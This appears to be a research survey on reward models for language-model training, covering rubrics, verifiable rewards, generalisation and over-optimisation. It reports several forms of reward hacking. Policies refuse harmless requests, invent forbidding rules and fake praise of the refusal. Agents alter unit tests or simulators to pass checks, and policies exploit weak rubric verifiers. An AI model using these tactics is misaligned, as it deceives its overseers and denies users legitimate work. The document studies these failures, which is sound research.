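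On a benchmark of prompts with several equally good answers, grouping made all four reward models better at treating those answers alike. GRM did so 79% of the time, up from 41%, but it scored better answers above worse ones 83% of the time, down from 97%. Skywork-Reward-V2 changed less, from 45% to 50% on the first measure and from 98% to 96% on the second.

The team also built reward models with a deliberate flaw. Most of the training comparisons favoured following instructions, and the rest favoured hedging words such as "possibly". When a fifth of the comparisons favoured hedging, a policy trained on the raw scores filled its answers with these words and became worse at the task. A policy trained on the grouped scores hedged less and performed the task about as well as before.

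Viswanathan and colleagues compared raw and grouped scores from ordinary reward models in 24 settings, using tests of maths and instruction-following. Grouped scores did better by more than one standard deviation in ten settings and never did worse by that margin. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because each setting had only three runs on a single 8-billion-parameter policy. In one setting, the average maths score was 51.6 with raw scores but 33.4 with grouped ones, because one grouped run failed. The grouped runs varied so much that this difference was still within one standard deviation.

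Another advantage of ranks is that no error, however large, can raise an answer above the top rank. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart. But an overrated answer can still reach the top group, and the policy will then learn from it.

### Rewards from automatic checks

Some developers avoid learned scores where they can. DeepSeek-AI (2025) trained its reasoning model, *DeepSeek-R1*, on maths and coding problems with verifiable rewards. A program compared the final answer with a known solution or ran the code against tests, and a second rule rewarded the correct format. The company did not use a neural reward model on these tasks because it had found that the policy might hack one during large-scale reinforcement learning, and because retraining the reward model would take extra computing power and complicate the process. It still used learned reward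 models for general helpfulness and harmlessness.

A pass-or-fail reward has no heavy tail, and the policy can't raise it by sounding confident. But it is still a proxy, because a program that just returns the expected outputs of three tests passes all three without solving the problem. Skalse's theorem and the analysis by Marklund and colleagues both apply to any imperfect reward, including one written in code. Marklund and colleagues describe a hypothetical agent that runs the software of an energy grid. It reduces the recorded number of outages by loosening the safety thresholds that trigger shutdowns, and it keeps passing its tests by altering the simulator. They compare this with recent reports of coding agents that modified unit tests to improve their benchmark results.

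The larger difficulty is that many tasks have no such check. Weng, Hu and colleagues note in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) that in writing or decision support, code can verify only surface requirements such as length, format and required phrases. Deciding whether advice is sensible or a story is moving requires some kind of judgement.

### Rubrics

Rubrics are the main attempt to bring some of the clarity of automatic checks to these tasks. For each prompt, a person or a language model writes a list of weighted criteria. A language model, often called the verifier, then checks whether an answer meets each one. The answer's reward is the total weight of the criteria it meets divided by the weight of all the criteria. If an answer meets criteria with weights of 5 and 3 but misses one with a weight of 2, its reward is 0.8.

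According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek no longer uses scalar reward models to train its V4 series. It still uses rules or test cases for tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, it prepares data with rubrics and uses the policy itself as a generative reward model. Reinforcement learning improves both the policy's answers and its judgements. DeepSeek says this makes scoring very robust and requires only a small set of human annotations, but its description of the method includes no comparison with a scalar model. A policy that grades itself may also fail to notice the mistakes it tends to make.

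Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested how well rubrics withstand optimisation. The team, at the data company Scale AI, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and scientific questions. The verifier was the cheap and fairly weak GPT-4o-mini in some runs and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in others. The gold standard was a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which applied the same rubrics.

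Every 25 training steps, the team took the criteria for which the policy had just begun to earn credit and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected. With the weak verifier, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. With the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 21% on medical questions and between 19% and 28% on science, with no upward trend. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak verifier about as much as the 7-billion-parameter policy.

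Scores on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with rubrics written by doctors, followed a similar pattern. The policy trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong verifier was still improving at the end.

Both verifiers made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, although the weak one made about seven times as many. They gave full credit for meeting part of a criterion, credited points that the answer only implied, or accepted a related statement in place of the one required. For example, an answer that recommends a blood test without explaining why might get full credit for the criterion "recommends a blood test and explains why".

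### Qualities the rubric omits

A better verifier can't correct a rubric that leaves things out. Mahmoud's team compared answers to medical questions from before and after training with the strong verifier. Three judge models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original policy on 78.4% when they judged without it. The table shows how their ratings without the rubric changed on a seven-point scale.

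| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The rubrics probably encouraged this. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that penalise errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6%. During training, answers went from meeting 27.6% of the first kind to meeting 42.5%, but the figure for the second kind fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers also grew longer and contained more false claims.

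A rubric might give equal weight to nine points an answer should mention and one criterion against false statements. An answer that covers three more points but adds a falsehood gains three tenths of the total score and loses one tenth, so the rubric rewards it. It is much easier to list what an answer should include than all the ways it could mislead.

The strong verifier reduced the harm. On medical questions, overall quality fell less than half as much as with the weak verifier, and on science the fall shrank from 1.65 points to 0.31. But Mahmoud and colleagues ran each set-up only once, and their evidence that the balance of criteria caused the losses is a correlation. The gold standard is itself a group of language models, which may miss the same flaws as the verifiers.

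The team found a warning sign that doesn't require outside judges. They have the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measure how much the probability of those answers drops when the rubric is removed. This gap shrinks as the policy learns the rubric's criteria. In all four main runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of when the panel's scores peaked. The training reward gave no such warning because it kept rising almost to the end. Developers could use the gap to decide when to stop training, but it doesn't measure qualities that the rubric omits.

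### Repairing rubrics

Other teams have changed how the rubric becomes a reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random part of the rubric at each training step and grades all answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria. A fixed template that satisfies the full rubric is then rewarded less reliably, but the method still doesn't reward qualities that the rubric omits.

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses automatic checks for individual criteria within a rubric. On questions about images, one language model extracts a value from the answer, such as a time or a position, and a program compares it with the correct value. That model never sees the correct value, so it can't copy it. A language model judges only the criteria that code can't check. If an answer fails an essential criterion, its whole reward is zero, so the policy can't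 compensate with extra detail. Compared with checking only the final answer, the method raised the average score over 15 benchmarks by 0.8 to 1.7 points, depending on the training data. It also gave credit to fewer failed answers.

Weng and colleagues average three scores. One comes from a rubric, one from code that checks explicit constraints, and one from a language model that rates the whole answer from 0 to 10. The overall rating can penalise a rambling or misleading answer even if no criterion mentions the fault. Training on this mixture raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average over five benchmarks from 51.4 to 60.1. During training, the team steadily reduced the weight of the overall rating. That rating is still a single number from a language model, and *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the ways policies tend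 to exploit such judges, including flattery, self-praise and length.

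## Which reward models judge unfamiliar material better

The four views lead to different predictions about how well reward models judge prompts and answers unlike the training data. If missing reasoning is the main weakness, a judge that writes out its reasoning should do better, because it can check an unfamiliar answer instead of relying on whatever features predicted the training labels. If the main weakness is the data, a scalar model trained on broad, carefully prepared data should do just as well. Critics of single-number scores would expect models that compare two answers directly to do better. The fourth view is mainly about what happens once a policy is optimised for high scores, so it predicts little here.

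### Three kinds of unfamiliar material

A reward model trained on comparisons of travel advice can encounter three kinds of unfamiliar material. The prompt can be new, as when someone asks for a proof. The answers can be new, as when a later policy writes travel advice in different words or at three times the length. The standard can also be new, as when users want two sentences but the original raters liked detail.

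If new users judge responses by a different standard from the original raters, even a reward model that reproduces the raters' judgement perfectly will score responses wrongly. Reasoning can't fix this unless the model has some information about what the new users want.

Benchmarks often differ from the training data in several ways at once. RewardBench, a common test of unfamiliar material, can differ from a training set in its prompts, in the models that wrote the answers and in how its makers chose the better answer. If two reward models score differently on RewardBench, we can't tell from the scores which of these differences caused the gap.

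### Same data, different reward models

Three studies each trained different kinds of reward model from the same base models on the same data. In *GRAM* (2025), Wang, Gan and colleagues compared a scalar model with a generative one that reads both answers and outputs a single token, A or B. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), Razin, Lin and colleagues compared a scalar head with the implicit reward in DPO, the log ratio of an answer's probabilities under the trained and starting policies. In *Long-form RewardBench* (2026), Huang, He and colleagues trained scalar and generative models on comparisons of long answers.

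The table gives accuracy in percent, with the scalar model first in each pair.

| Study and rival to the scalar model | Training data | Base models | Familiar test | Unfamiliar test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM, one-token verdict | 400,000 comparisons from Unified-Feedback | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 69.3 v 66.8 | RewardBench: 74.1 v 80.0 |
| GRAM, one-token verdict | The same | Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 68.3 v 65.3 | RewardBench: 72.8 v 78.8 |
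| Razin and colleagues, implicit reward | UltraFeedback (chat) | Six models, 1 to 8 billion | 75.2 v 64.6 | Reworded or translated answers: 66.5 v 60.2. Maths and code: 62.1 v 72.0 |
| Razin and colleagues, implicit reward | RewardMATH (maths) | The same six | 97.1 v 97.2 | Other maths answers: 98.8 v 51.5. Chat and code: 50.5 v 51.7 |
| Huang, He and colleagues, generative model | 30,000 comparisons of long answers | Qwen and Llama models | – | Scalar accuracy steady whatever the training length; generative accuracy higher after training on longer answers |

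Neither GRAM's comparison nor Razin's involves any written reasoning. They test how a model turns what it has read into a judgement.

### Reading two answers together

GRAM's one-token model led by about six points on RewardBench at both sizes, with gains in all four of the benchmark's categories. The scalar model's lead on familiar comparisons is less certain, because that test had 1,000 pairs and a gap of 2.5 points is only 25 pairs, which could be chance.

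The training loss doesn't explain the difference, because it is nearly the same for both models. Let z(A) and z(B) be the numbers that the output layer gives to the tokens A and B before converting them to probabilities. Ignoring all other tokens, the probability of A is

exp(z(A)) / (exp(z(A)) + exp(z(B))) = σ(z(A) − z(B))

Training the model to name the winner therefore minimises the Bradley-Terry loss, with z(A) − z(B) in place of the score difference. But z(A) and z(B) each depend on both answers, while a scalar model scores each answer separately. If two answers give different dates for the same battle, only the model that reads them together can detect the conflict.

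Another explanation, from the GRAM team, is that the generative task is harder. The model has to handle an instruction and two answers in one sequence, and this variety may stop it from overfitting. The team also tried to make the scalar model generalise better by training it to generate text at the same time. This raised its RewardBench score from 74.1% to 77.4% at 8 billion parameters but lowered it from 72.8% to 71.2% at 3 billion.

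Better training targets can help a scalar head generalise well. On HHH Alignment, the ordinary score of the two-headed model by Zhang, Liu and colleagues reached 83.2%, compared with 80.3% for GRAM's much larger 8-billion-parameter one-token model. The comparison isn't matched, because the two-headed model had extra human ratings to learn from.

GRAM adds two training stages to the one-token baseline in the table. The model first learns to write both answers to each prompt, without being told which is better. It then trains on the preference labels with label smoothing, which treats each label as only 90% certain. The full method raised the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 80.0% to 85.1% on RewardBench and from 66.8% to 70.4% on familiar comparisons. Label smoothing alone added only 0.7 points on RewardBench, so most of the improvement probably came from the first stage.

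A test on summaries supports this. After the unlabelled stage, the team trained the models on 5,000 labelled comparisons of summaries. Accuracy was 67.4% when the unlabelled text contained no summaries, 71.6% when it contained some and 74.7% when it contained only summaries. Training on unlabelled examples of a type of answer thus helps a model judge answers of that type.

### Scores that depend on wording

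The scalar head's advantage in Razin's experiments comes from the way each kind of reward changes during training. Assume that the hidden states stay fixed and only the last layer learns. After one training comparison, the scalar score of some other answer changes by approximately

η · g · h(new) · (h(chosen) − h(rejected))

where η is the learning rate and g is one minus the probability the model gave to the labeller's choice. Suppose the hidden states are (2, 1) for the chosen answer and (0, 1) for the rejected one, so their difference is (2, 0). A paraphrase of the chosen answer might have the hidden state (1.8, 0.9). Its score rises by 3.6ηg, even if it shares no words with the original.

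The implicit reward depends on the specific words in a response. If a prompt calls for a one-word reply and the labeller chose "Yes" over "No", training raises the output layer's score for "Yes" and lowers its score for "No". The scores for "Certainly" and "Never" don't change, so their probabilities change by the same factor and their implicit rewards stay equal. Razin and colleagues prove that, for one-word answers and fixed hidden states, an implicit reward model can do no better than chance on words it never saw in training. A scalar head can still rank those words correctly if their hidden states reflect their meaning.

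With longer answers, implicit reward models can do worse than chance. The team trained scalar and implicit reward models to prefer four replies that agreed with a statement over four that disagreed. Both learned these replies perfectly, but on paraphrases the scalar models stayed at 100% accuracy while the implicit ones fell to about 2%. The team trained all the parameters in this experiment, so the effect doesn't depend on the simplifying assumption.

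Having to write answers as well as judge them doesn't seem to explain why implicit models do worse on unfamiliar material. Razin's team tested this explanation on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Finding such a route is thought to be much harder than checking one. The implicit models couldn't produce a single valid route, but they picked the valid one 99.3% of the time, slightly more often than the scalar models (98.0%).

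These results don't count against reasoning judges, because the implicit reward measures how much likelier the model has become to write an answer, whereas a generative judge reads the answer and states a verdict. Razin's team also analysed a judge that reads one answer and uses the probability of "Yes" as its score. Like the scalar head, it depended mainly on hidden states, and it was more robust to rewording than the implicit models. Stating the verdict as a token therefore seems to make little difference to this kind of robustness. GRAM's gain is more likely to come from reading both answers together, although neither study varied that factor alone.

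In one case, after training on chat, the implicit models beat the scalar models on maths and code by almost ten points. The team left the reason for future work. After training on maths, both kinds were near chance on chat and code, so neither made up for training data that covered only one subject.

### Long answers

*Long-form RewardBench* found that scalar models generalise better than generative ones, which seems to contradict GRAM, but it tested a narrower change. Huang, He and colleagues sorted their 30,000 training comparisons into four groups by answer length and trained separate models on each. They labelled the training and test data in much the same way, so the groups differed mainly in length. The generative models' results also depended heavily on the base model, with those built on Qwen far ahead of those built on Llama.

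A second experiment tested whether a judge could find one kind of error in answers of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. The team inserted false statements or harmful phrases at various points in one answer and a correct or harmless counterpart at the same point in the other. GPT-4o became less accurate as answers grew longer and missed more errors in the middle. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork scalar model handled longer answers better but was most accurate when the errors came near the end. The team suggest this is because paired answers in training data often differ mostly in their later parts. Because the experiment tested only one model of each kind, it can't show that the format causes these patterns.

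Generative judges can also struggle when the number of answers changes, whereas a scalar model's task stays the same. Most of the benchmark involves picking the best of four answers. Judges fine-tuned to compare two often gave invalid replies, at rates ranging from 8% for one 8-billion-parameter model to 69% for another. When generative judges scored each answer separately instead, they produced many ties, which the benchmark counts as errors. Gemini 2.5 Flash's result fell from 73.6% when choosing among the answers to 40.8% when scoring them.

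Among existing models, a 3-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 came first overall with 74.9%, just ahead of GPT-4.1 with 74.6%. On maths, most scalar models scored around 70%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 90.2%. Huang, He and colleagues attribute this to written reasoning, but only one generative model had the large advantage. Claude Opus 4 scored 80.1% and GPT-4.1 78.4%, about the same as the small Skywork model's 78.7%.

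### Pairs on which reward models disagree

A fixed benchmark may miss a reward model's worst errors, and developers may tune their models to it. In *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) instead search for pairs of answers on which reward models disagree. They rewrote prompts from six benchmarks, collected answers from a pool of 20 language models, scored them with ten scalar reward models and put all the scores on a common scale from 0 to 1. For every two reward models, they took the ten pairs of answers on which the models' preferences differed most. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged the resulting 450 pairs.

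The ranking differed sharply from the one on RewardBench 2. An older 27-billion-parameter Skywork model built on Gemma came first, agreeing with Claude on 91.6% of its disputed pairs. The 8-billion-parameter Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2, despite its high benchmark scores, came last with 24.9%. The other two models from its series scored 26.0% and 37.6%.

These percentages measure each model relative to the others. When two models disagree about a pair, only one of them matches the judge, so the average has to be about 50% however good the models are. A score of 24.9% means that the model was usually wrong by the judge's standard on the pairs where it disagreed most strongly with another model, not that it misjudges three-quarters of ordinary pairs.

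Three researchers judged 200 of the pairs, and their majority agreed with Claude on 94.5%, so an odd judge doesn't seem to explain the result either. In several of the published cases, a reward model preferred a short answer to a fuller one that Claude thought better. This fits the finding by Fein, Lamparth and colleagues that some newer models had come to favour short answers after curation against length bias. The curation that raised benchmark scores so much may therefore have added an error that those benchmarks don't detect, which qualifies the case for better data. All ten models give scores, though, so the competition doesn't show whether generative judges would do better.

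### Changing the surface

In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026) changed the wording or form of familiar test items and measured how much confidence 26 scalar, generative and DPO-based reward models lost. Five of the changes, such as typing errors or an irrelevant web link, affect the prompt, and five, such as synonyms, translation or added structure, affect the answers.

Confidence is the Bradley-Terry probability that the model gives to the better answer. The team calculate the effect size of a change by dividing the average drop in confidence by the standard deviation of the drops. If a change lowers confidence by 5 percentage points on average and the standard deviation is 20 points, the effect size is 0.25. To test whether an effect could be due to chance, they randomly flip the signs of the individual drops many times and count how often the resulting effect is at least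 as large as the real one.

Zang and colleagues classed 21 of the 26 models as failing on chat. Only four, all with 13 to 34 billion parameters, showed no significant loss in any of the ten tests. Synonyms and translation caused the largest losses. Confidence fell much less on maths and code than on chat and safety.

Qwen3-8B, prompted to act as a judge, can be roughly compared with the Skywork-Reward-V2 scalar model, which is built on it. The prompted judge lost confidence in five tests and the scalar model in only two. But the scalar model's losses were larger, at 0.35 for synonyms and 0.44 for translation, compared with 0.11 and 0.14 for the judge. Preference training may have made the scalar model more sensitive to particular wording. However, the audit measures changes in confidence, which can be smaller simply because a judge was less accurate to begin with.

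### New standards

*RMGAP* (2026) tests whether reward models can serve people with different preferences, using answers that differ in style but not in correctness. The top model of 24 chose the preferred answer in 69.97% of pairs and picked the best answer from a larger set 49.27% of the time. Scalar models had the best balance of accuracy and consistency, while generative models tended to give up one for the other.

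The best scalar model scored 65.85% on reasoning prompts, about 7 points lower than on chat and safety. *RMGAP* attributes this to the form of derivations and code explanations, which leaves less room for stylistic differences. Solving the problem first can't help a judge much here, because if both answers are correct, it still has to decide which style the reader would prefer.

### Model size

Model size might also explain why studies disagree. In the seven-benchmark comparison by Wang, Wang and colleagues, scalar models led at 7 to 8 billion parameters, but the 70-billion scalar model scored only about 3 points higher than the best at 8 billion. The generative model RM-R1, trained from Qwen models, rose from 57.6% at 7 billion to 70.4% at 32 billion, and the team's own generative judge gained 9.5 points with size. The team concluded that generative reward models benefit more from size than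 scalar ones.

The evidence for generative judges is fairly strong, because each comparison keeps the training method the same. The evidence for scalar models is weak, because the 70-billion-parameter figure comes from a single model, INF-ORM, which has different developers and data from the smaller models. In experiments that kept the data the same, such as those in Skywork-Reward-V2 and WorldPM, larger scalar models did perform better.

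Much of the generative judges' gain also came from their base models. Without reward training, DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models scored 52.1% as judges at 7 billion parameters and 66.7% at 32 billion, a slightly larger rise than RM-R1's. The largest judge leads INF-ORM by only 1.1 points across the seven benchmarks. One of them, HelpSteer3, comes from the same source as part of that judge's training data, and without it the lead is 0.9 points.

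### Reasoning switched on and off

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of reasoning. The cleanest test is to run the same weights with and without a reasoning stage. *Multi-Crit* (2025) did this with InternVL3.5, a model that accepts images, asking it to judge answers by stated criteria. Reasoning helped the 8-billion-parameter version on every measure but did not significantly improve a version with about 30 billion. The comparison for Qwen3-VL is less clean because its reasoning and ordinary versions were trained separately. At the larger size, its reasoning version judged reasoning tasks better and open-ended ones slightly worse.

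*OSReward* (2026), which tests judges of AI agents operating computers, reports a similar result. More reasoning raised the weakest judge's score by a few points and the strongest judge's score by almost nothing. A majority vote among the top three judges beat the best single judge by only about one point, because the best judges tended to fail on the same cases.

If reasoning adds least to the strongest judges, as in these results, the large generative judges in the size comparison probably do well mainly because their base models already judge well, and less because they write out their reasoning. But this evidence comes from images and computer use, and may not apply to every kind of text.

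The benefit of reasoning also depends on the type of task. In *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026), reasoning improved judgements of maths and code, where a judge has to check intermediate steps. On factual recall and short questions, judges usually reached the same verdict with or without it. Reasoning sometimes did harm by bringing in irrelevant considerations. Law appears to be closer to maths. On the Chinese legal tasks in *LegalRewardBench* (2026), reasoning usually improved accuracy, and the language the model reasoned in made no consistent difference.

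How a judge is trained can decide whether reasoning helps at all. *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling* (2025) warns that treating preference judgements like any other text task in standard reinforcement learning can harm generalisation. Its alternative treats the reasoning as a hidden step within the Bradley-Terry model. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) kept an existing training method but rewarded judges for sound reasons as well as correct verdicts. This raised the JudgeBench scores of two Qwen3 judges, with 14 and 30 billion parameters, by more than 7%. Two reasoning judges with the same base model can therefore differ by more than many published gaps between reasoning and scalar models.

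Even a clean on-off test shows only that reasoning helps on a given benchmark, not that it helps more on unfamiliar material than on familiar material. Checking this requires training scalar, answer-only and reasoning models on the same comparisons and testing all three on both kinds of material. Mahan, Phung and colleagues came closest to this in 2024, and their reasoning model had an advantage only on unfamiliar material. Their result is the most direct evidence that reasoning improves generalisation, but it comes from a single base model.

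## Which reward models hold up when a policy is trained against them

Developers want an accurate reward model mainly to train a better policy. Training is a harsher test than a benchmark because the policy moves towards whatever the reward model overrates.

### How well accuracy predicts training results

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) measured how a reward model's accuracy relates to the performance of a policy trained on it. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. Each reward model served as the gold standard for the other nine, which gave 90 pairings of a gold model and a proxy. For each pairing, they compared the proxy's accuracy with the share of the possible gain in gold reward that a policy trained on the proxy achieved. If training directly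 on the gold model adds 2 points of gold reward and training on the proxy adds 1.5, the share is 75%.

The rank correlation between accuracy and this share was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. A correlation of 1 would mean that the more accurate proxy always gave the better policy. Proxies with similar accuracy sometimes led to quite different policies. All ten models had the same design and differed in label noise, so these figures may not apply to comparisons between different kinds of reward models.

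How well accuracy predicted results also depended on which answers the test compared. It predicted PPO results best when the test pairs set a very good answer against a middling one, and best-of-n results best when they set a middling answer against a poor one. Wen and colleagues suggest that PPO pushes the policy further, so the reward model has to rank better answers correctly.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test in *RewardBench 2*, using a benchmark in which a reward model mostly has to pick the one correct answer out of four. They also used 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 answers from Tulu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model. A reward model's benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answers it chose, averaged over seven sets of tasks.

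They then trained the same Tulu model with PPO against 17 of the reward models. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on the nine tasks used for the PPO column. The best-of-16 column covers different tasks, so its figures can be compared only with each other.

| Reward models | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine built from Tulu models, with training prompts like those used in PPO | 49.8 to 68.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
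| Three built from Tulu but trained on reversed labels | 6.1 to 42.0 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Two built from Tulu, with training prompts from another source | 65.6 to 66.7 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Three built from Llama 3.1 Instruct | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

The benchmark identified bad reward models but couldn't rank the decent ones. In the first group, the policy trained against the reward model with the lowest benchmark score reached 60.2, while the policy trained against the one with the highest reached 59.8. The Llama-based reward models had the best benchmark scores and chose the best answers out of 16, yet PPO against them barely improved the policy. Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct come from the same pretrained Llama model, so even a modest difference in later training seems to matter.

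Malik and colleagues didn't establish why, but they found that reward models rank answers from their own base model slightly higher than other reward models do. A reward model with a different base model from the policy's may therefore partly reward the policy for imitating that other model. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own policy's base model, instead of downloading the reward model itself.

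### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

A reward model can rank every answer correctly and still give the policy very little to learn from. Suppose answer C is the best, A is second and B is the worst, and a policy writes A half the time, B almost half the time and C hardly ever. One reward model scores C at 1, A at 0.01 and B at 0, which ranks all three pairs correctly. Another scores A at 1, B at 0 and C at −1, which ranks only A and B correctly relative to each other.

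If the policy has a separate adjustable number for each answer, policy-gradient training raises that number in proportion to the answer's probability times how far its score is above the average. For A, that product is 0.5 × 0.005, or 0.0025, with the accurate reward model and 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, with the inaccurate one. The inaccurate model therefore shifts the policy from B to A a hundred times faster. The accurate model's large score for C has almost no effect at first because the policy almost never produces C.

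The relevant quantity is the reward variance, the variance of the scores over the answers that the policy actually writes. It is 0.000025 for the accurate model in this example and 0.25 for the other. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that the time needed for any fixed gain in reward grows at least as fast as

(reward variance)^(−1/3)

A thousandfold drop in variance thus raises the minimum time at least tenfold. This holds for both the gold reward and the proxy, however accurate the reward model is. It doesn't apply to best-of-n, where a perfectly accurate reward model always picks the best answer. This may be one reason accuracy predicts best-of-n results better than PPO results.

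In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy on prompts from UltraFeedback and used a strong reward model as the gold standard. They trained five proxy reward models on different mixtures of answers from this policy and answers from other models. They made a sixth by shrinking the gaps between the gold reward's scores without changing the order of any answers. They put all the rewards on a common scale so that bigger numbers alone wouldn't give a reward model higher variance.

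The sixth model was 100% accurate, but its reward variance was 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the other five. Gold reward rose much more slowly with it than with proxies that ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's own answers correctly. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on one proxy raised gold reward more than training on the gold reward itself, which had a variance of 0.26.

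After one pass of training, reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the rise in gold reward. Accuracy on other models' answers correlated at −0.51 with that rise, but that figure comes from a handful of reward models, one of which was built to be accurate and hard to learn from. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the rise best, with a correlation of 0.94.

Accuracy mattered more as training went on. Gold reward levelled off sooner with the proxies and sometimes fell. Proxies that did well on other models' answers but badly on the policy's own were ineffective for training and tended to cause reward hacking. One such proxy was right on 76% of pairs from other models and 59% of pairs from the policy.

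The best reward model also depended on the policy. When Razin's team trained several Pythia and Llama policies against four public reward models, none of the four gave the highest gold reward for every policy. Training against the model with the greatest reward variance raised that model's score the most, but the model was inaccurate, so the gold reward didn't rise to match. GRPO's rescaling of rewards should offset part of the variance effect, although the team report that their conclusions also apply to GRPO.

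### Reasoning judges as teachers

The reward models trained for these three studies all gave scores without reasoning. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale (2026) compared judges with and without reasoning. They followed Gao's method of using a large model as the gold standard, and chose gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. It scored each answer from 0 to 9, and in the prompt the team told it to treat any answer crafted to win a high score as very poor.

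The team trained Qwen3 judges on about 164,000 of these scores. The non-reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned to output only the score. The reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 8 billion, first learned through distillation to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning and score. A round of GRPO then rewarded them for scoring close to the gold judge, which mainly improved the formatting of their output.

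The policies were instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, trained with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps. To make the reward finer than ten levels, it was calculated as the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each. For example, a judge that assigned a probability of 60% to 9 and 40% to 8 produced a reward of 8.6.

Every policy trained against a non-reasoning judge ended up severely reward hacking, whatever the judge's size. Most reached the maximum score of 9 from their own judge, while the gold score rose and then collapsed. With larger judges, the gold score peaked higher and collapsed later. None of the four KL penalty strengths tested with the 14-billion-parameter judge prevented the collapse.

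The gold score kept rising for policies trained with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. Policies trained with the 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge still over-optimised, though less severely than those trained with the non-reasoning judge of the same size.

### High scores from deceptive answers

Liu and colleagues found the reason for the sudden rise when they read the answers from the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. The policy had stopped doing what users asked. It refused harmless requests, invented a rule that forbade them, and added text that made the answer appear to have ended. It then added what looked like an outside assessment praising the refusal. It did this in all of the more than 100 examples the team inspected.

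The gold judge accepted the invented rule and scored such answers highly. The team rewrote the judge's prompt several times to target this behaviour, but the judge still failed to detect it.

The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. Arena-Hard is a benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. On its creative-writing questions, the Llama policy scored 89.6%, just above DeepSeek-R1 at 89.2% and below OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%. On its hard prompts, which include software and maths problems, the Llama policy scored 39.1%. The two Qwen policies scored lower, which the team attributed to differences between the base models.

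The Llama policy trained against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge found answers that fooled both that judge and the gold judge. Proxy and gold scores therefore rose together, which would usually mean that the reasoning judge had prevented over-optimisation, but here the rising gold score is not evidence that it held up. A developer who relied on these scores would have released a model that refuses to write an essay about good habits.

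Liu's team also tested judges that compare two answers. After training, the 8-billion-parameter reasoning version agreed with the gold judge on 94.8% of pairs and the non-reasoning version on 90.0%. The Llama policy hacked the non-reasoning judge in the familiar way. When trained against the reasoning judge, it scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the hard prompts, close to o3's 86.8%. It again did this with deceptive answers, which added requirements that the user had never stated and that the policy's own answer met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these additions as part of the user's request and marked the other answer down for ignoring them.

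### Distillation, reasoning length and rubrics

Agreement with the gold judge on fixed answers was a poor predictor of these results. The table shows seven of the judges that scored one answer at a time. It gives agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

| Judge | Agreement | Gold score of the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion, no reasoning | 87.8 | Collapsed |
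| 14 billion, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Collapsed |
| 8 billion, reasoning learned by GRPO alone | 86.0 | Collapsed |
| 8 billion, distilled, about 43 tokens of reasoning | 79.9 | Suffered more from hacking than with 200 tokens |
| 8 billion, distilled, about 200 tokens | 86.0 | Better, but below the full-length judge on average |
| 8 billion, distilled, about 980 tokens | 89.3 | Kept rising |
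| 4 billion, distilled, full-length reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |

Distillation made a large difference. The 4-billion-parameter distilled judge and the 8-billion-parameter judge trained by GRPO alone agreed with the gold judge almost equally often, but only the distilled judge produced policies with high gold scores. Reasoning alone was therefore not enough, and a Qwen3-4B judge that reasoned without special training also produced only limited improvement.

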